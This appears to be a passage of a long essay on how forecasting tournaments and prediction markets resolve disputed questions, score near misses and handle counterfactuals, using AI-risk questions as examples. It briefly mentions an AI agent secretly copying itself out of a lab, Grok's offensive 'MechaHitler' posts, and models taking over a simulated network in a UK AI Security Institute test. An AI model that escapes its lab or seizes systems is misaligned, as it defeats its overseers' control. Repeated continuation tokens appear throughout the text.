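The adjustments helped the hedgehogs more than the foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse. But according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, only implausibly large amounts of credit closed the gap in accuracy. Other adjustments did no more to close the gap. Tetlock adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, which helped both groups, and gave extra credit to people who had been right with extreme probabilities. Adjusting for disputes over what had happened made little difference, because foxes and hedgehogs raised them about equally often.

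This was a sensible way to use partial credit, because Tetlock only needed to know whether any reasonable amount of it would overturn the main finding, not how close each event had come to happening. Organisers of AI tournaments could do the same by publishing their rankings with near misses counted at 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If the order is the same in all three, readers can tell who did best without settling how much a near miss is worth.

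Using experts' own claims of near misses in a live contest would be a mistake. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts often asked for leniency because their prediction had been a near miss, but almost none extended it to others who had predicted something that didn't happen. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) had already found experts rejecting accounts of what almost happened when those accounts undermined their preferred view of the past.

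Credit on request also destroys the incentive to be honest. Suppose forecasters can have any No changed to 0.3 by pleading a near miss, and someone believes an event has a 10% chance. Reporting 10% without a plea has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. Reporting 37%, and pleading if the event fails to happen, has an expected penalty of

0.10 × (1 − 0.37)² + 0.90 × (0.37 − 0.3)² = 0.044

The exaggerated forecast halves the penalty. Graded resolution avoids this because the judge records the same r for every forecaster, including those who said the event was very unlikely and would prefer that the near miss go unmentioned.

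In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a later paper on holding intelligence analysts to account, Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could inflate accuracy scores with overly generous rules that reclassify errors as "almost right" or "just off on timing". They compare this to the behavior of division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance, which produced steady growth on paper but cost the company money.

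They also give a case in which strict scoring seems unfair. In 1988, an expert on the Soviet Union thought the country would fall apart within ten years, but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the expert was wrong about the shorter period, but far closer than colleagues who expected the union to last. With a series of deadlines, such as 1993 and 1998, the expert would not have needed to ask for leniency. The expert would have scored badly on the first question and well on the second, and the colleagues badly on both.

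## How tournaments and markets settle disputed questions

A forecaster who thinks a question was resolved wrongly has to persuade whoever has the power to resolve it. On some platforms this is an administrator who isn't allowed to compete, but on others it is someone who may have bet on the answer.

### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

Metaculus resolves the questions in its competitions at its "sole discretion", and the question writers have no say. Its administrators gain little from any particular answer, because the rules bar employees and their families from competing.

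Metaculus administrators go by a reasonable reading of the written criteria. When they cannot give an answer, they mark the question Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict, and Annulled if the facts are clear but the question is not. The $3 billion loss with traces of a criminal gang in the network would be Ambiguous. If agents had plainly extorted a $1 billion ransom, but it was unclear from the criteria whether a ransom counts as damage, the question would be Annulled. Nobody gets a score in either case, but researchers can tell from the label whether they need better evidence or a better question. Until April 2023, Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for both.

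Metaculus also gives a reason to annul questions that cannot realistically resolve No. One example is "Has an AI agent secretly copied itself out of a laboratory?" Someone might find a copy, but nobody can show that none exists. If the judge annuls the question whenever nobody finds a copy, the only scored answer is Yes, so forecasters get the best score by predicting 100% whatever they believe.

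Anyone can challenge a Metaculus resolution by tagging the administrators in a comment. The administrators demand stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open, which encourages forecasters to report unclear wording early. Metaculus can still correct a resolution after announcing the winners, but it generally leaves prizes and rankings unchanged.

Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that helps identify superforecasters, also leaves the decision to the company that runs it. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange where people bet real money on events, does the same. Kalshi earns fees whichever side wins, so its main stake in an answer is its reputation with customers and regulators.

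On Manifold, where people bet a play currency called mana, a market's creator can resolve it using their own judgment and may also bet on it. Users can report a bad resolution to the moderators, but under Manifold's moderator guide, they should overrule a creator only if everyone agrees that the resolution is wrong. A resolution that is defensible, "even if poorly", stands. A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. If the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on an answer, or they cancel the market.

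Manifold also lets a market's creator resolve it to any percentage between No and Yes. A Yes share pays 1 mana if the market resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No. Suppose a trader bought Yes shares in the $3 billion case at 0.20 mana each. If the creator resolves the market to 60%, each share pays 0.60 mana. If the moderators cancel the market, the trader gets back 0.20 mana per share and earns nothing for predicting the incident.

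Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that when something partly or ambiguously happened, a judgment such as "this counts as 75% YES" is fairer than cancelling the market after an endless debate. However, the site generally recommends resolving fully to Yes or No unless the creator has a good reason not to, and it reserves cancellation for moderators and staff. The fairness of a percentage depends on the person choosing it, who on Manifold can see everyone's bets and may have placed some.

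Polymarket, where people bet cryptocurrency, sends disputes to UMA, a separate system in which holders of a digital token vote on the outcome. According to Polymarket's *Market Clarifications*, the platform sometimes publishes guidance on what a question means, but UMA's voters make the final decision. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards, so they do well by predicting how other voters will read the question. That usually means reading it correctly, but not always. Voters may also have bet on the outcome themselves.

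The Forecasting Research Institute uses its forecasters as judges for some questions that no public source could settle. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, launched in June 2025, that answers repeated surveys about AI progress and its effects. In one question, panellists read descriptions of slower and faster AI progress and predict what share of the panel will later choose each one as the best match for what happened. Panellists could vote to make their own forecasts come true, but one vote in a large panel makes little difference.

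The answers to such a question are easy to misread. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that the institute had presented predicted vote shares as probabilities, and the institute changed the wording of its report in response. A predicted vote share can differ widely from the probability of a majority. If a forecaster expects 55% of the panel to choose the fastest scenario, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance that a majority chooses it is about 84%.

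### The letter and the intent

Many disputes are about whether a judge should follow a question's wording or its author's intent. On Tradesports, an early betting exchange, people bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment on a matter of national security, so the market resolved No. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such a question misaligned, meaning that its wording may be clear but does not capture what the person asking wants to know.

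In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim argues for resolving questions by their intent. Forecasters want clear rules, but the people who read forecasts want to learn about the world. A question meant to be about how many people caught COVID-19 in early 2020 could end up being about how quickly authorities rolled out tests. A question about AI incidents could likewise end up being about how diligently one database collects them.

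Manheim compares the choice to one in accounting. American accounting relies heavily on detailed rules, and clever accountants keep finding gaps in them. International standards rely more on principles such as good faith and consistency, which also apply to tricks nobody foresaw. People who write questions about AI agents have a similar problem, since they cannot list every way an agent might cause damage.

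People with money at stake can also exploit precise wording. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a Polymarket question about how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in one week. The rules measured the change in the account's total tweet count over the week, so deletions offset new tweets. Someone tipped the rapper a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more for deleting tweets. One trader made at least $30,000 on the market.

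The argument for resolving questions by the letter of their criteria is that forecasters need to be able to trust those criteria. They choose to take part based on the published criteria, and they cannot forecast well if they have to guess how a judge will reinterpret the wording. A reader of Manheim's essay argued that uncertain resolutions do more harm than slightly wrong ones. The reader had become less comfortable with Polymarket after it, in the reader's view, changed the criteria of a market on a US election. The reader also doubted that judging by intent can work beyond a small group of like-minded people. People who forecast AI risk are not like-minded, and someone who expects a catastrophe may sincerely disagree with someone who thinks the danger is hype about what a question was meant to capture.

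As a compromise, Manheim replied that the intent should decide between interpretations if the wording seems ambiguous, but should not change the answer if the wording is clear. The reader objected that what is clear to one person is often unclear to another.

This happened in 2025, when people traded more than $200 million on the Polymarket question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" In late June, the Ukrainian president attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. The rules did not define "suit." *Market Clarifications* explains that early discussions and disputes had generally settled on a Western-style suit, but that Polymarket did not issue a clarification. UMA's voters chose No, although traders who had read only the rules could reasonably have expected a Yes. Polymarket could have avoided much of the argument by adding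 the agreed meaning to the rules as soon as it emerged, before anyone knew what Zelenskyy would wear.

More precise rules can discourage people from asking questions. In the discussion under *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant agreed that the average Manifold market is far too vague but pointed out that many people would never ask their questions if they had to meet Metaculus' standard.

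Manheim's compromise seems the best scoring rule for AI risk, because forecasters can usually tell in advance what clear wording requires. But a judge who follows the literal wording should also record what happened. "No, because the Pentagon would not confirm a launch that took place" is more useful to a researcher than "No", and the explanation does not change anyone's score.

### A standing council of AI experts

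Some AI questions need a judge who understands the technology. In 2019, the forecasting group Parallel Forecast launched a trial version of an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of researchers who would resolve difficult questions for any forecasting project. The group planned to start with at least five members from different organisations and technical fields, and perhaps expand to twenty or more. Members would meet about once a quarter, decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and publish their verdicts for later question writers to build on.

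The council was meant for questions that a diligent administrator could not settle by looking up the answer. If researchers abandon one benchmark (a standard test of AI) for another, a council can judge whether a score on the new one is equivalent to the score specified in the original question. It can also decide whether a system relied on "hard-coded domain knowledge", a phrase that even specialists interpret differently.

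The council could also judge abilities that nobody had tried to demonstrate. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 an AI system would learn to play the board game Othello better than any human purely by playing against itself. This was very probably possible with 2020 technology, but a strict judge would have to resolve the prediction as No if nobody had built such a system. The council's organisers suggested asking instead whether experts would be more than 95% confident that an attempt would succeed.

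Metaculus can name a Resolution Council, which may be a single person, in the criteria for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The council chooses the answer that best fits the question, and its decision is final. The question about $1 billion of damage from AI agents would be a good candidate for a council, since establishing the cause could take months.

An expert council still has to earn forecasters' trust. Under the 2019 plan, members did not have to justify their votes, so forecasters would struggle to predict the next verdict from the last one. The council should also publish the vote split, because a majority verdict alone doesn't show how close the decision was. Many of the best-qualified experts work for AI companies or have publicly committed to a view about AI's dangers. Members should at least abstain when a question concerns their employer.

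### How OpenAI's risk ratings resolved

The 2025 AI Digest survey shows how much a judge may have to decide even when a question names its source. Besides the benchmark questions, the organisers asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers in four categories. At the time, OpenAI rated each danger low, medium, high or critical before accounting for safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework behind these ratings. The new one tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion and changed the old category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN). In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) how they would handle the change. The table compares their plan with the final results that Epoch AI published.

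| Category | Rating needed for Yes | Median forecast | Organisers' position in May 2025 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Already Yes | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Already Yes | Yes |
| CBRN | High | 30% | Will be ambiguous | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | Will be ambiguous | No answer |

The first two were easy to resolve because OpenAI had raised those ratings before it changed the framework. The copies of both questions on Metaculus, *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* and *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*, also resolved Yes. Voiding the persuasion question was reasonable because OpenAI had stopped publishing that rating, so the organisers had nothing to check. They called this outcome ambiguous, but by Metaculus' definitions it would be an annulment, because what had happened was clear and it had overturned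 an assumption of the question.

In May, the organisers wrote that they would be unable to resolve the CBRN question. OpenAI's latest models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in the new biological and chemical category anyway. But OpenAI had already reported that some of its tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Giving that help would have crossed the old threshold for High, so this would have been a near miss if the deadline had been in May.

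In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a computer to carry out tasks, and treated it as High in the biological and chemical category as a precaution. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and its *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. *GPT-5* reports the same decision about OpenAI's next major model, in almost the same wording.

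Reports soon left out the caveat. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that OpenAI had classified the product as High and that this meant it could give novices meaningful help. The survey's final table lists only "Yes".

The organisers were probably right to drop their plan to void the question, because they had asked what OpenAI would report, not what its models could do. The narrower category is not a serious objection either, because helping someone create a biological threat was enough for a High rating under the old definition. But a strict judge could have refused to count OpenAI's statement, because the question asked whether OpenAI would report a model "as having" a score of High, and OpenAI said only that it would treat the model as High.

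The choice matters a good deal for the scores:

| Resolution | Brier penalty for a 30% forecast | Brier penalty for a 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Half credit | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Annulled | none | none |

The 30% is the survey's median, and the 10% is a forecast shown on another Metaculus copy, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*. The 10% forecast scores much worse than the 30% forecast if the question resolves Yes, and better if it resolves No.

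It also affects what people learn from the survey. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had underestimated CBRN risks, mainly because they did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help. It added that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, "seems to have met this bar", and cited a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts had drastically underestimated such help. That evidence may well support the conclusion, but the Yes resolution adds little support, because OpenAI made the decision without knowing whether its model had crossed the threshold.

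Forecasters on this question had to predict a company's behaviour as well as its technology. Epoch AI suggests that some gave a low probability because they expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks. OpenAI instead declared High out of caution. A cautious company will declare High early, and one that wants to avoid costly safeguards will declare it late, so the date of the declaration is a poor measure of when the danger arrived. Organisers could ask separately whether the company will apply the safeguards for High and whether it will report evidence that a model meets the definition. ChatGPT Agent would have resolved the first question Yes and the second No.

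The survey's organisers decided other questions by what the questions were meant to measure. They had asked for the best score on all seven tasks in the RE-Bench test, but used a score that covered only five. When Elon Musk's AI company xAI acquired the social network X, they said they would estimate xAI's revenue from AI alone, because they wanted to measure the economic value of AI models. Both decisions were sensible, although a strict judge might have annulled the RE-Bench question.

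In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland explains that he was in charge of resolving the questions and chose the scoring method, so he had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. Three of his colleagues appeared on it by name, in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413. There is no sign that this influenced any decision, and Lifland was open about his role. But AI Futures Project is known for predicting rapid AI progress, and it was judging whether such progress had occurred. Using an outside judge for the two or three disputed questions would have taken little effort.

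### A gold medal, a chatbot and a hacking test

Manifold ran a market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, with a deadline of the end of 2025. The olympiad is a contest for school students, so an AI system cannot literally win a medal. The natural reading is that the system must score enough points for gold, but the title does not specify who should mark the answers or how much time the system may take.

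In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. A question on whether AI would reach gold by the end of 2024 would have resolved No on this near miss. The score also overstates how close the systems came under contest conditions, because they took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

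A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35, enough for gold. The contest's official coordinators had marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had recruited former medallists to mark its own. If only OpenAI had succeeded, a judge would have had to decide whether marking arranged by the company was good enough. Google's result made that decision unnecessary, but the market still did not resolve until 9 December, almost five months after the announcements.

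One prediction in *AI 2027* posed a harder problem. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die and Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically towards users. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts.

AI Futures Project called the Grok episode a potential counterexample and considered it as extreme as the earlier incidents. But a footnote to the prediction excluded cases in which users prompted or encouraged the AI to say such things, and users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it. The graders did not decide how much the episode should count.

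The footnote was a good idea, because users can get a chatbot to say almost anything if they try. But it treats prompting as either present or absent. A chatbot always responds to some input, so a judge needs to know how much encouragement is too much. The criteria could have required that the chatbot produce such statements for users who had not asked for anything offensive, which a judge could have checked in individual posts. As it stands, people can defend the prediction by citing the footnote or dispute it by citing the posts.

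The same graders were more lenient about *AI 2027*'s prediction that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. They did not think there had been much of this, but agents were working more autonomously, so they judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct. That is a fair description of what happened, but such leniency is hard to apply evenly when people grade themselves. One reader of their assessment was stricter about the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", and gave it a B or B minus because *AI 2027* had never defined the word.

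In a third case, the doubt concerned the conditions of a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, reported that AI models had taken over a simulated company network while the models' safeguards were switched off and a setup error gave them extra access. A forecasting question might have asked whether any model would pass this test by a given deadline.

Switching off the safeguards matters a great deal if the question is about what an ordinary customer could do with the product, but not if it is about what models are able to do, because safeguards exist to stop a model from using abilities it has. The setup error is harder to deal with, because it gave the models access the institute had not intended, so they passed an easier test than the one forecasters had in mind. Read literally, a question that said only "pass the test" should resolve Yes. If the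 criteria specified the starting conditions, the result would not count, and a model would have to pass a repeat of the test before the deadline for the question to resolve Yes. Either way, the judge should record the error next to the answer, since a pass with some unintended help is much stronger evidence of hacking ability than a failure.

### Automated question writers and judges

Wording questions carefully and judging their outcomes take time, and Bosse and colleagues tried to automate both. Their AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, searched the web, and drafted 14,073 questions with detailed criteria. Other agents then rated each draft for quality, clarity, and whether an AI system could resolve it. The researchers kept only drafts with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions. These had deadlines between mid-October and the end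 of December 2025, and AI agents resolved them in January 2026.

The study reports that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. Both figures come from a random sample of 100 questions that one expert forecaster carefully resolved. The expert thought that 3 should be annulled, and found 4 errors in the agents' answers: a false Yes, a false No, and two questions that the agents answered but should have annulled. To allow for the small sample, the study adds one failure and one success to each count, which gives rates of 4/102 (3.9%) for questions that should be annulled and 5/102 (4.9%) for errors.

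| | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need annulling | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Wrong resolutions | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

Bosse and colleagues present the 3.9% as better than Metaculus' annulment rate of about 8%, but the range of uncertainty includes 8%, so the sample does not establish that the automated questions are better. In the study's second, less favourable check, outside forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully. They rejected another 16.8% as technically sound but trivial or uninteresting.

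The comparison also favours the automated system because the questions ran for at most about three months. Over longer periods, sources disappear and definitions go out of date. OpenAI's framework went out of date within four months after the survey's first questions closed. The study's largest topics were regulation, US government policy, and markets, where an official source usually publishes the answer. None of its twelve topics was AI.

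The automated judges were biased against annulling questions, which would matter for disputed incidents. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and when they disagreed, a fourth running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the questions. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. The full system annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, whereas the expert's sample suggests that nearly 60 should have been annulled. On the North Korea question, such a judge might well have found reports of the launch and recorded Yes, although the rules required confirmation from the Pentagon.

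People could still use these agents to save work. The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, and the expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so a person could have checked all the disagreements in about 28 hours. That would miss cases where all three agents made the same mistake, so a person should also confirm that the permitted source published an answer, especially when the agents agree on Yes for a question about an AI disaster.

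## Claims that an event would have happened but for something

A judge can learn what happened from the permitted source, but can't learn from any source what would have happened otherwise. In the payment-system case, security experts say the losses would have passed $1 billion if a patch had not closed the hole in time, but the question still resolves No. A forecaster who gave the event a high probability will probably think the score is unfair, and may be right.

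### Experts who said it almost happened

Philip Tetlock's 1998 study of experts on world politics looked at how forecasters respond when a prediction fails. Tetlock collected predictions several years ahead and questioned the experts again once the deadlines had passed. In 1988, some expected the Soviet Communist Party to grow more authoritarian over the next five years. Others expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher, and others expected Canada to break up. All were wrong. Tetlock asked them, and colleagues who had been right, how far they agreed that the failed prediction had almost come true. The table gives their average answers on a nine-point scale.

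| Subject | Experts who were wrong | Experts who were right |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| South Africa | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Canada | 7.6 | 6.8 |

Those who were wrong about the Soviet Union pointed to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which collapsed within days. Those who were wrong about South Africa said that events could easily have turned out differently without F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. The two groups came closest to agreeing about Canada, probably because that near miss could be measured. Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by about one percentage point.

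Tetlock listed four other defences. Experts said that the conditions for their prediction had never been met, that an outside shock had broken the usual link between cause and effect, that the event would still happen, or that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to count against a theory. Afterwards, the mistaken experts were almost as confident in their reading of the situation as those who had been right (6.5 against 6.8 on average). In a paper the following year, Tetlock reported that mistaken experts who relied heavily on such defences tended to keep their confidence, while those who did not lowered it.

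Tetlock warned against dismissing all of this as excuses, because any of the defences could be true. The 1991 coup, for example, might have succeeded. But the experts were less willing to accept such claims when a near miss counted against their own views. Some believed that whenever one state grows too powerful, others unite against it, so Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock suggested to them that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations. They seldom denied that Göring could have done so, and most often replied that it would have made little difference in the end. People with a strong need for simple, settled explanations were the most likely both to insist they had been almost right and to deny they had been almost wrong.

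An ordinary 80% forecast already includes a 20% chance that something, such as a patch or a bungled coup, will prevent the event, so about 10 out of 50 such forecasts should fail. If 25 fail, the forecaster has underestimated how often something intervenes, even if all 25 explanations for the failures are true. This is a good reason not to give forecasters partial credit whenever they claim to have been almost right. The argument is less useful for AI catastrophes, because nobody has made 50 independent forecasts of them at 80%.

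### Warnings that work

A forecast can also score badly because people believed it. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 30% chance that agents will cause $1 billion of damage before the end of 2027. Vendors and regulators respond by fixing the weakest systems, which lowers the chance to 3%. The damage doesn't happen, and the forecaster gets a Brier penalty of 0.09, while a rival who said 3% all along gets 0.0009.

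The No resolution provides almost no evidence about the original danger. If the forecaster was right about the danger, the chance of a No after the fixes was 97%, and if a sceptic was right that it had never been above 1%, the chance was at least 99%. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.02, but readers of the scores would think the warning had been a false alarm.

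Sometimes no published number can be accurate. Suppose officials act only if the forecast is above 10%. Publishing 30% then brings the risk down to 3%, while publishing 3% leaves it at 30%. The forecaster gets the lowest expected Brier penalty, 0.034, by publishing just over 10%. The penalty is 0.10 for publishing 30% and at least 0.25 for any figure too low to trigger action. The score encourages a warning in this case, but the published figure is well away from both possible risks, 3% and 30%.

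Karger and colleagues want tournaments to help prevent disasters rather than just predict them, and say it would be poor form to celebrate predicting a disaster that someone could have prevented. An organiser could seal forecasts until the deadline to keep them from affecting the outcome, but then nobody could use them to prevent the disaster. It is better to ask forecasters for one probability if officials act and another if they do not.

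### The effect of a six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, for its next model. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that this was a sequel to a September essay in which Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development. According to the new essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay runs from November to January, lasts at least six weeks, and is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

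The next day, however, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's modelling found the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two statements are compatible because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in a race, while Lifland was estimating when anyone would reach dangerous capabilities, given that Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

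No observation can settle Lifland's estimate directly. People will learn when dangerous capabilities arrive given that Anthropic waited, but not when they would have arrived if it hadn't. Even if researchers could rerun history, they would need a very large number of runs to test the estimate. If luck alone gave the arrival date a standard deviation of one year across runs, detecting a difference of 2.5 days at two standard errors would take 8 × (365/2.5)² runs with the delay, or about 170,000, and as many without it.

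A computer model avoids this problem because its users can run the same simulated history twice, with the same random events, and change only the delay. This gives the delay's exact effect in the model, but not necessarily in the real world. Forecasters can be scored on some of the model's inputs, such as when Anthropic starts pretraining or how much its existing models speed up research in the meantime. Getting these wrong would weaken a forecaster's case for the figure of 2 to 3 days, but getting them right would not confirm it.

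The estimate also depends on exactly what it removes from history. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety. An estimate for the delay alone leaves out any effect of that move.

### Conditional questions

An organiser scores a conditional question only if a stated condition comes true. Suppose a government may adopt a rule that restricts AI agents. The organiser asks for the chance of $1 billion in damage if the government adopts the rule, and the chance if it does not. Forecasters commit to both forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so they cannot make up excuses later. After the deadline, the judge scores the forecast whose condition came true and cancels the other.

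Forecasters do best by reporting honestly on both, since an annulled branch adds nothing to their penalty whatever they said. But the honest answer may not reveal what the rule does, because governments tend to adopt such rules when they are already worried. Suppose there is a 20% chance that agents turn out to be hard to control. In that case the government adopts the rule with a probability of 80%, and otherwise with a probability of 10%. The rule halves the risk either way:

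| | Chance of this case | Chance of the rule | Risk with the rule | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hard to control | 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Agents easy to control | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The overall chance that the government adopts the rule is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24%. If it does, the chance that agents are hard to control is 0.16/0.24, or two-thirds, and the best forecast is ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 1% = 13.7%. If it does not, the chance that agents are hard to control is 0.04/0.76, or 5.3%, and the best forecast is 4.0%. A minister who compares the two forecasts would conclude that the rule more than triples the risk.

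Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a workshop paper from June, write the first kind of probability as P(Y | X), the chance of Y in the worlds where X happens. The minister needs P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if someone reaches in and makes X happen. The two are equal if a lottery decides whether to adopt the rule, because a lottery is as likely to pick it when agents are easy to control as when they are hard to control:

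| Best forecast of the risk | Government decides | Lottery decides |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Without the rule | 4.0% | 9.6% |

The lottery column correctly shows that the rule halves the risk. Without a lottery, an organiser could ask separately about worlds where agents are hard to control and worlds where they are easy to control. The answers would show the same halving, but only if the organiser has thought of everything that affects both the government's decision and the danger, and a judge can measure it.

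A lottery also guards against a kind of manipulation. If officials choose whichever option forecasters rate as safer, someone who wants the rule can claim that the risk without it is 90%. Officials then adopt the rule, the judge annuls the other branch, and the claim is never scored. If officials instead promise to let a lottery decide in, say, 5% of cases, and the organiser scores only those, anyone who lies about a branch risks a worse score. The drawback is that the other 95% of questions go unscored.

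A software vendor could randomly choose which customers get a patch first, though no government will randomize a national rule. Vendors often release updates in waves already, so randomizing the order would take little extra work. Suppose AI agents break into 2% of the customers still waiting for the patch and 1% of those who have it. About 1,200 customers in each group would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors, provided that one break-in does not lead to another. Forecasts of both rates could then be scored within weeks.

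It is easy to read too much into conditional forecasts, such as those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest described earlier. Hadshar, in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the contest, reports how some participants answered a survey afterwards. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. For AI experts, the figures were 2% and 6%. The two questions are not quite comparable, because the second did not say that AI had to be the cause. The increase also does not measure how much safer people would be if governments blocked the technology, because a world that still lacks it in 2070 might be one where a great war had stopped the research.

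### Worlds that can be rerun

Intelligence agencies rely on counterfactual claims whenever they draw lessons from a failure. Almost nobody had measured how accurate such claims were when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a programme to do so, according to its page *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. Since nobody can rerun history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

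Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. Organisers ran a simulation once and gave participants a detailed report on it. One report covered 500 turns of the strategy game Civilization V, which the computer had played against itself. The Inca became by far the strongest power, and the question was whether they would still have done so if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. By running the game many times with and without the river, the organisers could work out how much difference it made and score the answers.

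Four teams competed across four simulations, which included an invented epidemic called PurplePox. Students training to be intelligence analysts served as the control group. A team of 30 superforecasters answered about 100 questions in a year and finished 0.6 standard deviations above the students. The research company Raytheon BBN came second, at 0.37 above them. Its team consisted of members of the public who had passed intelligence and personality tests, and they followed a set procedure that alternated between working alone and working together. A third team, from Charles River Analytics, did about as well as the students.

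The superforecaster Ezra Karger began each Civilization question with the 50 practice games that the team could run. Each game had six players, which gave 300 cases, and Karger calculated how often each outcome occurred before reading the report on the game being forecast. People who claim that a patch prevented a disaster rarely start with a base rate. They could ask how often attacks that got as far as this one went on to cause damage on the scale they claim.

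The results are encouraging for counterfactual reasoning as a skill, but they come from a single round, and Quartz reported them before any research paper did. The psychologist Don Moore doubted that the skill would carry over to other settings. Knowing the subject was not enough to predict well. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, said that epidemiologists who advised the superforecasters on PurplePox were "way off" in their own predictions.

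*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from November, applied the same idea to 24 AI models. The researchers paused each simulated world, described it to the models, and continued it 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event happens gives its probability, so a forecast's score no longer depends on how a single run happened to turn out.

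Suppose Ana and Ben, who gave 20% and 2% chances of at least $1 billion in damage, had been forecasting such a world. In the run that counts as its history, the damage stays below $1 billion, so Ben gets a much better ordinary Brier score. But the damage reaches $1 billion in 150 of the 1,000 reruns, so the true chance was about 15%. Ana does better if forecasts are scored by their squared distance from 15%, with 0.0025 to Ben's 0.017. Rerunning the world is the only method that directly shows how close it came to disaster, rather than how large the damage was.

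Lee and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted the effects of an intervention. For a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people, they asked how many would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

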